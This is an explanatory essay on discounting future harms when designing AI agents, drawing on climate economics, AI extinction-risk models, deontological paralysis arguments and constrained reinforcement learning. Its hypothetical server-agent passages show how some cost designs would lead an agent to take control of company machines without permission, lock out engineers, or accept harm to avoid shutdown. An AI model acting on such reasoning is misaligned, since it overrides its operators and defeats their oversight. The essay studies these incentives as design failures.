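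The price of an outage can still change quickly for other reasons. Suppose an outage usually costs customers 100 but would cost them 400 during the company's annual sale, 200 hours from now. The designer can give the agent these prices and use one discount factor for both harm and benefit. Separate constant factors for harm and benefit couldn't represent these prices, because the price they imply would keep rising after the sale.

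A schedule of prices also stays the same when the agent replans, as long as the agent knows the date, whereas the price implied by two discount factors changes. Health economists have a related problem. Attema and colleagues report that an analyst who discounts health at a lower rate than money can make a treatment look cheaper by discounting everything to an earlier year. The £1 million programme costs £100,000 per life if the analyst discounts to its starting date, and £61,400 if to ten years before. An agent's designer could influence its choices in the same way by changing the date to which it discounts.

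In *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies*, Claxton, Asaria and colleagues (2019) recommend against dual discounting because it makes an analysis less transparent. They want analysts to report costs and health effects year by year, then convert them into common units using explicit assumptions before discounting them. Others can then change an assumption without working out what a discount rate was meant to include. A designer could similarly record an agent's expected harms by date before applying any price or discount.

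Greaves defends a separate discount rate for health on practical grounds. Modelling every influence in every case takes a lot of work, different analysts would do it inconsistently, and many wouldn't do it at all. Her defence concerns uncertainty and the indirect benefits of good health, such as higher productivity, but it also applies to rising prices. So a designer who expects the price of harm to rise steadily, but cannot forecast it in detail, may reasonably use a lower discount rate for harm as an approximation. Greaves warns that people may later forget why they chose such a rate and mistake it for pure time preference.

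A price schedule doesn't correct a discount factor that is too low for other reasons. If the agent discounts everything by a factor of 0.99 per hour, it counts the outage during the sale as a loss of only 53.6, although the outage would cost customers 400.

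## How should a small chance of a future catastrophe be discounted?

Standard discount rates, such as the British Treasury's, assume that people will be richer in future. A catastrophe could make them much poorer, or leave nobody alive, so a planner who uses the usual rate ignores part of the danger. Economists developed most of the arguments about this problem for climate change, and some now apply them to AI.

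### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually derive a discount rate for consumption from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey:

```
r = δ + η·g
```

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, someone whose consumption rises by 1 per cent gets about 2 per cent less from an extra dollar. In *Discounting: A Review of the Basic Economics*, Heal (2007) points out that r can be negative if consumption is falling, so a later loss counts for more than an earlier one.

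Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006, called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus thought that cuts should start small and grow. Much of their disagreement came from the discount rate:

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of losing $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
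| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

Stern chose a low rate of pure time preference (δ) on ethical grounds. Nordhaus appealed to opportunity cost and chose parameter values that match the return on ordinary investments. The difference in δ explains less of the gap between their valuations than one might expect. If Nordhaus adopted Stern's δ but kept his own η (how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer) and g (the growth rate of consumption), the present value of the loss would be only $18 billion.

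The table treats the loss as certain. If its chance is 1 per cent, the usual method is to take 1 per cent of the last column, which gives $2.5 billion or $47 million. This method takes the discount rate, the probability and the state of the rest of the economy as given, but all three are open to question for a catastrophe.

### When nobody knows the right rate

In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a planner who is unsure of the discount rate should average the discount factors, not the rates. Suppose the rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent:

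```
at 1%:     1/1.01^100 = 0.370
at 7%:     1/1.07^100 = 0.001
average:                0.185, equivalent to a constant rate of 1.7%
```

The loss of $1 trillion is then worth $185 billion today. At the average rate of 4 per cent, it would be worth about $20 billion. The effective rate is 3.9 per cent for a loss next year, 2.3 per cent at 50 years and 1.35 per cent at 200 years. It falls because the 7 per cent case soon adds almost nothing to the average present value, which then depends almost entirely on the lowest possible rate.

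The economist Christian Gollier showed that a similar calculation gives the opposite result. A dollar invested today will be worth an average of $435 in 100 years, which is equivalent to a rate of 6.3 per cent, and the highest possible rate has the most influence on this average. Gollier and Weitzman later agreed that the solution is to weight each case by how much people would value extra money in it. The effective rate then falls toward its lowest possible value, as Weitzman had argued.

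The uncertainty must also persist. If the rate were randomly reset to 1 or 7 per cent every year, good and bad years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would stay at 3.9 per cent at every horizon. A planner should change the schedule only after learning something new. An agent that starts again at 3.9 per cent whenever it replans, with unchanged beliefs, has the same time-consistency problem as an agent with two discount factors.

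### Preventing a catastrophe as insurance

People buy fire insurance although it loses money on average, because it pays out when they need money most. A precaution can be worth more than its average benefit for the same reason. The standard formulas in finance are

```
riskless rate:            r_f = δ + η·g − ½·η²·σ²
rate for one project:     r   = r_f + β·η·σ²
```

where g is average growth and σ is the standard deviation of growth. The project's β is the percentage by which its benefit rises when consumption is 1 per cent higher. A toll road has a positive β, because people drive more when they are richer. Insurance has a negative β, so its benefits merit a rate below the riskless one.

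For ordinary ups and downs, the adjustment is tiny. With η = 2 and σ = 3 per cent, a β of −1 lowers the rate by 0.18 percentage points. A possible catastrophe has a much larger effect. Suppose consumption will grow at 2 per cent a year for a century with a probability of 95 per cent, but will otherwise fall to half of today's level. With η = 2 and no pure time preference, an extra unit of consumption in 100 years is worth 0.019 of today's units in the good case and 4 in the bad one:

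| When a project pays | Value today per unit of expected benefit | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the catastrophe does not happen | 0.019 | 4.0% |
| In both cases | 0.218 | 1.5% |
| Only if the catastrophe happens | 4 | −1.4% |

The same planner with the same ethics uses three different discount rates. The Ramsey formula with 2 per cent growth gives a rate of about 4 per cent, which is right only for projects that pay off in the good case. Stern's *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change* criticises many economic models for assumptions about growth and damage that nearly exclude catastrophe.

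A precaution resembles insurance if its benefits are largest when people are poor. In 2018, Dietz, Gollier and Kessler estimated that cutting emissions has a β close to 1 over the next hundred years. In their analysis, the main uncertainty is how fast the economy will grow, and a larger economy also has more to lose from warming. Cutting emissions therefore brings the largest benefits when people are rich, so those benefits should be discounted at more than the riskless rate. Uncertainty about the climate lowers β, so the insurance argument is stronger for measures aimed at the worst climate outcomes than for climate policy as a whole.

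### Losses without a known limit

The formulas above assume that the planner knows how uncertain the future is. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) examines what follows if the planner has to estimate that uncertainty. He combines 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and adds an allowance for gases that warming itself releases. From these he estimates a chance of roughly 5 per cent that temperatures eventually rise by more than 10°C, and roughly 1 per cent that they rise by more than 20°C. He considers these figures extremely crude and says his argument does not depend on them.

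In the simplest version of his model, the growth of consumption follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. People can only estimate its width from a limited number of observations, so they have to average over curves of many widths. The result is a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of an extreme loss shrinks much more slowly than under a single bell curve. Meanwhile, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises steeply as people get poorer. The following made-up probabilities show how the two effects combine when η is 2:

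| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Chance, fat tail | Value × chance | Chance, thin tail | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 6 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 8,100 | 123 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 1 in 25,600 | 3,906 | 1 in 10³² | 10⁻²⁴ |

A planner can ignore everything below the first row if the tail is thin, but if it is fat, each row matters more than the one above it and the sum is infinite. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem, and it implies that society should give up any amount today for one certain unit of consumption in the future. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough. Pure time preference of 1.5 per cent a year would divide every product by about 20 over two centuries, but with the fat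 tail, moving two rows down increases the product by more than a factor of 20.

Weitzman sets a floor under consumption because he doesn't consider infinity a usable answer. He derives the floor from what a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end. If the implied value of the society's survival is 100 times annual consumption per person, a typical figure for a single human life, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 per cent. If the planner counts all worse outcomes as if consumption stopped at the floor, the fat-tailed total in the example is about 9 with the higher floor and 205 with the lower one.

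Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people are so averse to risk that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. This is a good objection to the infinite result, since nobody behaves as if a tiny risk of extinction justified unlimited spending. It is weaker against the finite version, in which the answer depends heavily on a floor that nobody knows how to set. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

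The designer of an AI agent can keep the agent's sums finite by capping the penalty for any disaster at, say, 1,000, but the cap may then influence the agent's decisions more than the discount factor does.

### Several catastrophes at once

Heal recommends the Ramsey rate for projects too small to affect the whole economy. Preventing a catastrophe may affect the whole economy, so his recommendation may not apply. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when prevention has effects that large, a planner cannot assess one catastrophe at a time.

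In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both now and later. With η = 2 and no discounting, welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption in the two periods:

```
prevent neither:   −(1/1     + 1/0.25)   = −5.00
prevent one:       −(1/0.65  + 1/0.325)  = −4.62
prevent both:      −(1/0.4225 + 1/0.4225) = −4.73
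```

Society would pay up to 40 per cent of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe while the other remains a threat. If each project cost 35 per cent, both would pass when assessed separately, but preventing only one catastrophe is better. Paying for the first project makes society poorer, so the second payment hurts more. The threat of a second catastrophe also makes preventing the first more valuable. If there were only one, society would pay at most 33 per cent.

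Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule for preventing several catastrophes as "benefits add, costs multiply", with both measured in terms of utility. A planner therefore has to compare whole combinations of projects, because starting with the best single project and adding the next best can give the wrong answer.

They apply the rule to seven threats, using rough estimates they describe as speculative. With δ = 2 per cent and η = 2, society should prevent a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η = 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism or storms. A higher η gives more weight to severe losses, and they assume that a climate catastrophe, though rare, would cut consumption by 20 per cent on average.

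The result also depends on the discount rate, δ. If δ is 0.1 per cent, as Stern proposed, and η is 2, their formula favours preventing all seven catastrophes, and the share of consumption worth paying to prevent the climate catastrophe rises from 4.8 to about 15 per cent.

The usual method still works when the projects are few and small compared with the economy, or when η is 1. An agent can therefore judge minor precautions separately, unless together they use much of its time or money.

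### When the agent can change the hazard rate

Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent is an estimate of the yearly chance that humanity ceases to exist. His review accepted only one kind of uncertainty as a reason for discounting, "uncertainty about existence" (quoted in Cai and Nitta, *Treating the Future Equally*). At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century is 9.5 per cent.

Unlike a shutdown, extinction leaves nobody to benefit or suffer later, so this hazard rate is a reason to discount everything after the event, but not the event itself. It also works as a fixed discount factor only if the planner can't affect it. Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that raises the value of the present period from 100 to 105 but also raises the chance of extinction before the next period from 1 to 3 per cent. The next period is worth 1,000 if people survive:

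```
                               no shortcut               shortcut
fixed factor of 0.99:   100 + 0.99·1,000 = 1,090   105 + 0.99·1,000 = 1,095
actual survival chance: 100 + 0.99·1,000 = 1,090   105 + 0.97·1,000 = 1,075
```

With the fixed factor, the agent takes the shortcut for a gain of 5 and overlooks an expected loss of 20. No fixed factor corrects this, because the same factor applies to both columns.

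An agent that has to keep expected total harm below a limit could make a worse mistake. If its model records no harm after an extinction, raising the chance of extinction lowers the expected total of later harm and makes the limit easier to meet. The designer has to count the extinction itself as a harm at least as large as the value of everything it would prevent people from having.

A planner who models the hazard correctly may still have less reason to reduce it when it is high. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent it, because the risk leads people to discount the future. Suppose each year of human survival is worth 1 and the chance of extinction is the same every year. The expected value of the future is then 1 divided by that chance, the same formula as for the effective horizon. Avoiding an additional one-off risk of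 1 per cent is worth 10 if the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, but only 0.1 if it is 10 per cent.

This reasoning assumes that the danger never passes. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent this year but 0.1 per cent a year afterwards, reducing this year's risk by 1 percentage point is again worth 10. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a "time of perils", in which humanity is advanced enough to face high risks but too poor to spend enough on safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that faster growth might be the better policy if it shortens this period.

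A planner must also avoid counting the same risk twice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), which studies how much AI extinction risk society should tolerate, notes that a discount rate may already reflect people's fear of extinction, along with impatience and other motives. If a model explicitly includes AI risk, the only hazards in its discount rate should be those the decision doesn't affect.

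### Economic models of AI catastrophe

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. With η = 1, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η = 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should not use AI at all in either case.

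The discount rate has no effect on these results. Extinction would destroy the value of every future year and higher consumption would increase it, so discounting shrinks the harm and the benefit by the same proportion.

The discount rate does matter in his second model, in which society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. Adoption brings unlimited consumption immediately, and it may also halve the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. Its last two columns differ in the rate of time preference minus the birth rate:

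| η | Death rate | Net rate of 1% | Net rate of −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | Unchanged | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 2 | Halved | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | Halved | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If AI only makes people richer, a planner who discounts less is more cautious, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also lets people live longer, the same planner accepts a very large risk. Deaths act like a discount rate in this model, so longer lives lower the total effective rate, which in the last column falls from 0.55 per cent without AI to 0.05 per cent with it. The lower rate makes the future about eleven times as valuable, so the planner would accept a 91 per cent chance of losing everything to get it.

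This extreme result depends partly on population growth, because fewer deaths with an unchanged birth rate make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. His models also treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

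In his 2025 paper, he assumes that society will develop AI and calculates how much it should spend on making AI safer. Spending in his model directly reduces the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the discount factor accounts for any other existential risks. In the main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and a life is worth $10 million. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year, even if future generations count for nothing. Counting one future generation raises this to 29.5 per cent.

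Jones discounts at about 1 per cent a year and doesn't test other rates. Using Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent in his equation lowers the best level of spending to about 11 per cent of GDP, and removing discounting raises it to about 17 per cent. The rate has a modest effect because the catastrophe is at most ten years away and the value of a life, which comes from current government policy, already reflects how people discount their own later years. How well spending reduces the risk matters more. When Jones varied his assumptions at random, spending nothing was best in a third of the simulations, mainly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

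Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to the distant future. The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus therefore matters much less for a catastrophe that could happen within a decade or two than for climate damage a century away.

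## Would an agent that never discounts harms be able to act?

A designer who worries about late harms could keep discounting benefits but set the discount factor for harms to 1, so that every harm counts in full whenever it occurs. The main philosophical objection is that almost everything an agent does eventually leads to some harm, so such an agent might do nothing at all. Whether it does depends on whether it counts all harm or only the harm it causes.

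### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, start from an ordinary drive to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who goes on to affect other people's lives and the timing of their children. Over the centuries, the drive causes fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and it prevents others. The driver can't foresee any of them and has no reason to expect more of one kind than the other. (Not every drive alters a conception, but MacAskill and Mogensen need only a significant risk.)

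They add two moral premises that are common among people who think morality is about more than producing the best outcome. The first is that causing a harm is worse than allowing an equal harm. The second is that the reasons against causing a harm are stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. In a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide would have to run over someone on the path. The first premise explains why killing one is worse than letting five drown. But the driver would also be actively saving five people, so the conclusion that the driver must stop needs the second premise too.

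Suppose a harm counts double if the agent causes it. An act has a foreseeable benefit of 5, and over the centuries it also causes 1,000 unforeseeable harms and 1,000 unforeseeable benefits of size 1. If the agent does nothing, just as many harms and benefits happen anyway:

```
act:          5 − 2·1,000 + 1,000 = −995
do nothing:       −1,000 + 1,000 =    0
```

MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it as evidence against the premises. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument notes that the conclusion would still hold if indirect effects were slightly more beneficial than harmful. In this example, acting would have to bring over 995 more benefits than doing nothing.

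An agent that discounts only benefits has the second premise built in, even if its designer has never thought about it. At a reward factor of 0.99 per hour, a benefit three months away counts for practically nothing, while a harm centuries away counts in full. With no extra weight on the harms it causes, the agent evaluates the same act as follows:

| What the agent counts | Acting | Doing nothing | Choice |
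|---|---|---|---|
| All harms and benefits, in full | 5 | 0 | Acts |
| All harms in full, late benefits not at all | −995 | −1,000 | Acts |
| Only what it causes, in full | 5 | 0 | Acts |
| Only what it causes, with harms in full and late benefits not at all | −995 | 0 | Does nothing |

Refusing to discount harm therefore paralyses an agent that discounts benefits and ignores the harms it merely allows, but not an agent that counts all harm, because to that agent doing nothing looks just as harmful as acting. Adding a safety budget of 20 makes matters worse, because the agent in the last row may not act and the agent in the second row has no permissible option.

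Discounting harms as well would end the paralysis, but it would also make the agent neglect late harms that it can foresee.

### Which distant effects count as harm done?

The server agent can still act because its model covers only disks, routines and customers. It never considers whether its work might change when somebody travels home. An agent with a broader model would need a principled reason to leave such effects out.

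The philosopher James Lenman holds that effects nobody could foresee are ordinarily irrelevant to whether an act is right. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that "foreseeable" cannot just mean more probable than some fixed threshold. Suppose pressing a button might kill one person, with a probability just below the threshold. Anyone who learned that it had the same chance of killing a million people would have to reconsider. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, adds that anyone can foresee that the drive will harm somebody, even though nobody can foresee whom. Someone who spills a chemical into a well, knowing it will eventually create poison, does harm even if they don't know when or how.

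Perhaps an agent doesn't do harm if the harm results from other people's choices or a very long chain of events. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an arms trader who sells to a brutal dictator, and with a button that sets off millions of unknown mechanisms in a box, which kill a member of the audience. Both the trader and whoever presses the button do harm. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, has a better counterexample. You cut off another driver, who turns out to be on the way to rob a bank. The robbery happens a few minutes later and unfolds differently, but you haven't harmed its victims. The drive to the supermarket may be similar if it replaces one child with another whose life contains about as much harm.

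The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that the special rule against harming should cover only harms that people intend or use as a means. Nobody intends the distant accidents, so the rule would not forbid the drive. But it also would not protect the person on Foot's path, whose death is a side effect. This is a serious defect for a designer, because most delayed harms are side effects. The server agent, for example, doesn't intend the outage when it switches off the clean-up routine.

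Unruh's own solution, proposed in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), is that when an act raises nobody's risk, the reason against causing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The drive is as likely to prevent any particular person's early death as to cause it, so it doesn't raise anyone's risk. Unruh compares it to replacing a loose rock on the rail of a motorway bridge with an identical one. The new rock may hit a driver whom the old one would have missed, but beforehand the swap didn't put any driver in more danger. Putting a rock on an empty rail would.

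MacAskill and Mogensen had already objected to a similar view using a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more patients on board. Everyone's chance of survival might improve, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh answers that each kind of harm counts separately, so a better chance of reaching hospital doesn't cancel the increased risk of being run over. This answer depends on how finely one divides harms, since the ambulance passes Unruh's test if "dying on the road" counts as a single kind.

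The risk test is still the most useful reply for a designer, who has to list the relevant kinds of harm anyway. Switching off the clean-up routine raises the risk of an outage from almost nothing to near certainty, so the test counts it as a harm of about 100, no matter how late the outage comes. Moving customers between two equally reliable machines changes who suffers from the next hardware failure but doesn't raise anyone's risk, so the test counts it as no harm.

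Doing nothing can also cause harm. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case in which an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. They find it implausible that you would merely be allowing the death if you lay still. A server agent could likewise break the database by stopping halfway through an upgrade.

### Breaking a rule now to avoid breaking it later

Counting late harms in full can make an agent more willing to break a rule today. Suppose the server agent has scheduled a job that will delete five customers' records at step 200. It can't cancel the job, but it can block it by deleting a sixth customer's records now. Each deletion has a cost of 1:

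```
                     delete one now     let the job run
cost factor 1:             1            5
cost factor 0.99:          1            5·0.99^200 = 0.67
```

The undiscounted agent deletes the sixth customer's records no matter how late the job is due. With a cost discount factor of 0.99, the agent deletes them only if the job is due within 160 steps. Under an undiscounted safety budget of 1, the agent would even have to delete them, because letting the job run would exceed the budget.

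Philosophers call a related puzzle the paradox of deontology. Most people think it is wrong to violate one person's rights even if this prevents two other people from committing similar violations (Hurley 2013, *Paradox of Deontology*). A common explanation is that everyone is responsible for their own violations and has no duty to minimise the total. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that this explanation gives no guidance when all the violations are one's own, as when someone can kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. Johnson denies that she may minimise her own killings, and argues that the rule against killing depends on the time as well as on the agent.

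Kamm considers someone who has put two people in mortal danger and can save them only by murdering a third. As Unruh reports, Kamm thinks the murder is wrong because people have a status that makes them inviolable, and permitting the killing of one person to save two would lower that status for everyone. Douglas Portmore replies that a minimising view can also forbid the murder, if the agent should minimise the number of people she treats as mere means. She has already treated the first two that way, and murdering the third would add one more. Unruh doubts that this is the real objection to the murder, because a false promise also uses someone as a means, but making one to save two people from serious harm seems permissible.

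A rule tied to the present act forbids the server agent from deleting the sixth customer's records, even though five customers then lose theirs. Unruh shows that such a rule can also be too strict. Suppose a factory owner releases extra toxic waste into a river and filters out the same amount at the same time. This puts nobody in more danger, but a rule applied only to the release still counts it against the owner. A rule that sums effects over time is too lenient, because it allows someone to puncture an ex-boyfriend's tyres and make up for the risk by giving more to charity.

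Unruh proposes a rule against any action that makes the agent more likely to do a particular harm to a particular person. Under this rule, the factory owner may release the waste and filter it, unless the filters protect only one bank of the river. The server agent may not delete the sixth customer's records, because that customer was in no danger before.

The case for summing over time is much weaker if the five deletions are violations the agent itself would commit later, because it can decide not to commit them. An agent that follows the present-act rule at every step deletes nobody's records, whereas an agent that minimises the sum can treat a forecast of its own misconduct as a reason to misbehave now. The forecast probability only has to exceed 20 per cent, because five violations at that probability amount to an expected total of one violation.

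### Causing harm and preventing it

Suppose other people's mistakes cause one outage somewhere in the company every 1,000 steps, and each outage does 100 units of harm. The server agent could prevent half of these outages by taking permanent control of all the company's machines without permission, which would reduce expected harm by 0.05 per step. Taking control would lock the engineers out and immediately do 20 units of harm.

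| What the agent counts | Harm done now | Later harm prevented | Takes control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm, cost factor 0.99 | 20 | 5 | No |
| All harm, cost factor 0.999 | 20 | 50 | Yes |
| All harm in full, for 10,000 steps | 20 | 500 | Yes |
| Only harm it causes, in full | 20 | Not counted | No |

Lasting influence is valuable to an agent that minimises all harm because the agent can use it to prevent a little harm at every later step, and those small amounts add up. Without discounting, the harm prevented by taking control outweighs the harm caused by doing so after 400 steps. If the run never ends, the harm prevented would outweigh any finite harm today.

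MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred way out of paralysis has a similar structure. They suggest that people may act if they aim to improve the whole long-run future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction, because the expected benefits are then as large in scale as the indirect harms. But this means that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". According to the Forum reply, even this solution fails, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a future with astronomical suffering more likely, and if causing harm is much worse than failing to benefit, that risk should rule out the work. Unruh thinks people have a limited duty to help build institutions that reduce future harm.

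An agent that counts only the harm it causes has no reason to prevent outages caused by other people. It even has a reason to refuse wider access, since any mistakes it made with that access would be its own.

The agent can still have a narrower reason to keep its influence. Suppose it has switched off the clean-up routine and plans to restore it at step 100, but the engineers want to shut the agent down at step 50. If nobody else restores the routine, the agent will have caused an outage with a harm of 100. It would therefore accept a harm of almost 100 to stay running, unless it could prevent the outage with less harm by telling the engineers about the disk. A rule that counts only harm from the present act removes this reason to resist shutdown, because the routine is already off. But it also removes the agent's reason to switch the routine back on.

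### When undiscounted sums are infinite

If a run never ends, the undiscounted total of any recurring harm is infinite. An agent that causes an outage every 100 steps then has the same total as one that causes one every 1,000 steps. Cai and Nitta cite the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who observed in 1960 that the real numbers don't have enough room to label all the levels of satisfaction that endless plans can produce, unless earlier satisfaction counts for more.

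A chance of shutdown at each step keeps the expected total finite for harms that happen only while the agent is running. For example, an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step and causes an average of one outage every 1,000 steps will cause an expected total of 0.1 outages. This reasoning does not apply to harms that continue after the agent has stopped, such as fraud that goes on for as long as a leaked customer list circulates.

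A designer can use other measures instead of the total:

| Plan | Total outages | Average per step | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outage now, then none | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Five outages, then none | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| One every 1,000 steps forever | Infinite | 0.001 | 100% |
| One every 100 steps forever | Infinite | 0.01 | 100% |

The average harm per step distinguishes between the two endless plans but is unaffected by any finite number of outages. An overtaking comparison uses running totals instead, and ranks one plan above another if, from some step on, its total harm so far is always lower. This ranks all four plans in the order shown, but it cannot rank every pair. If one plan has outages at steps 0, 3, 4, 7, 8 and so on, and another at steps 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 and so on, the plan with the lower total keeps changing forever.

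Cai and Nitta prove, for a model of economic growth, that a planner can often find the best endless plan by solving the problem for a fixed number of periods and then letting that number grow. Their proof requires two conditions, and without such restrictions the method can fail. Suppose an agent can collect a gain only once, and the gain grows by 1 at every step. For any fixed horizon, the best plan is to wait until the last step, so as the horizon grows, the plan becomes never to collect the gain. Cai and Nitta also compare plans by the ratio of their running totals, while the usual criterion uses the difference. If both totals are infinite, four extra outages don't affect the ratio, just as they don't affect the average.

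An agent doesn't need to discount future harms if it measures them by the probability of ever causing one, because that probability can't exceed 1. This measure suits harms that can happen only once, such as destroying the only copy of the order history. For harms that can recur, such as outages, it gives the agent no reason to avoid a second after the first.

A limit on this probability can also bring back paralysis. Suppose the agent must keep its chance of ever causing an outage below 5 per cent, and each step of work carries a risk of 0.1 per cent. The agent can work for 51 steps and must then stop. To continue indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the risk per step. A gradual reduction that halves the risk every 35 steps would be just enough.

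## Which designs make late harms count in full?

The simplest way to make late harms count in full is to set the cost factor to 1 and keep discounting reward. Two cases from the server example show how well this and other designs work. In the first, a postponed violation, the agent plans to delete customer records at step 200. In the second, a delayed harm, the agent switches off the clean-up routine tonight, which causes an outage at step 200.

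### Undiscounted risk beside discounted reward

An early version of this design comes from Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They mark some states as error states, for example those in which a chemical plant might explode. Entering one ends the run at a cost of 1. Because the agent can pay this cost only once, the undiscounted sum of costs has a simple meaning:

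```
E[ c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + ... ]  =  probability of ever entering an error state
```

The agent maximises discounted reward while keeping its risk, the probability of reaching an error state, under a limit. Suppose the limit is 15 per cent and deleting records leads to an error state. An agent that is certain to delete them at step 200 has a risk of 100 per cent, which is over the limit. If risk were discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, it would be 13.4 per cent and the agent would be within the limit.

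The agent maximises its reward, weighted by ξ, minus its risk. ξ starts at 0, so the agent first learns the safest policy it can. The algorithm then raises ξ until the risk in some state exceeds the limit. Learning at each value of ξ converges under standard conditions if the two discount factors are equal. If they differ, the agent may switch back and forth between policies forever, because the best policy can depend on the time and the algorithm considers only policies that depend on the current state. Feinberg and Shwartz's method for two discount factors doesn't help, since it requires both to be below 1.

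Geibel and Wysotzki tested a discount factor of 0.9 for rewards and 1 for harms, so late harms counted in full. Their grid had 36 cells, with 11 error cells along two edges and two goals, one right beside the error cells. Each move had a 21 per cent chance of going in a wrong direction, and the risk limit was 13 per cent. The safest policy had an average value of 0.442. A policy that ignored risk reached 0.46 but broke the limit in two cells. The algorithm settled on a policy between these two that kept to the limit wherever the safest policy did. It stabilised because the learning rate shrank to zero, but in other preliminary experiments the agent oscillated, mostly between sensible policies.

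They also tried a compromise in which the agent learns from the discounted risk, but the undiscounted risk determines when the algorithm stops raising ξ. On the grid, this produced the same policy. It is a simple safeguard for any designer who needs discounting to make learning stable.

The larger experiment involved controlling the flow from a tank into a distillation column. With a 10 per cent limit on the risk that the tank level would leave its permitted range, the squared deviation from the ideal flow was 0.02, compared with 0.048 for an earlier analytical method. Both discount factors were 1 and each run had only 16 steps, so the experiment provides no evidence about unequal factors.

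*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) also gives risk its own discount factor, but it uses two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. Before each action, the agent estimates the discounted probability of a future safety violation, and if this is too high, a recovery policy takes over and steers the agent back to safety. With a risk discount factor of 1, the estimate is the probability of any future violation, however late. The agent first learns to make this estimate from recorded violations, so it needs to commit fewer itself to learn.

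In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times as efficiently as the next best of five earlier methods. On a physical robot, it did so three times as efficiently. These comparisons test the whole design, so they don't isolate the effect of the risk factor.

The clearest evidence that a cost factor of 1 can be hard to learn with comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SaFormer*. They trained agents from recorded runs of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and limited the total torque on its joints to reduce motor wear. Wear at the last step matters as much as wear at the first, so the undiscounted total is the natural measure. The table gives the average total cost at a cost factor of 1 on three sets of recordings:

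| Recordings | Cost limit | Agent with no limit | BCQ-L | CPQ | SaFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4,490 | 4,532 | 4,530 | 4,548 | 4,487 |
| Medium-replay | 4,300 | 4,449 | 4,444 | 4,408 | 4,290 |
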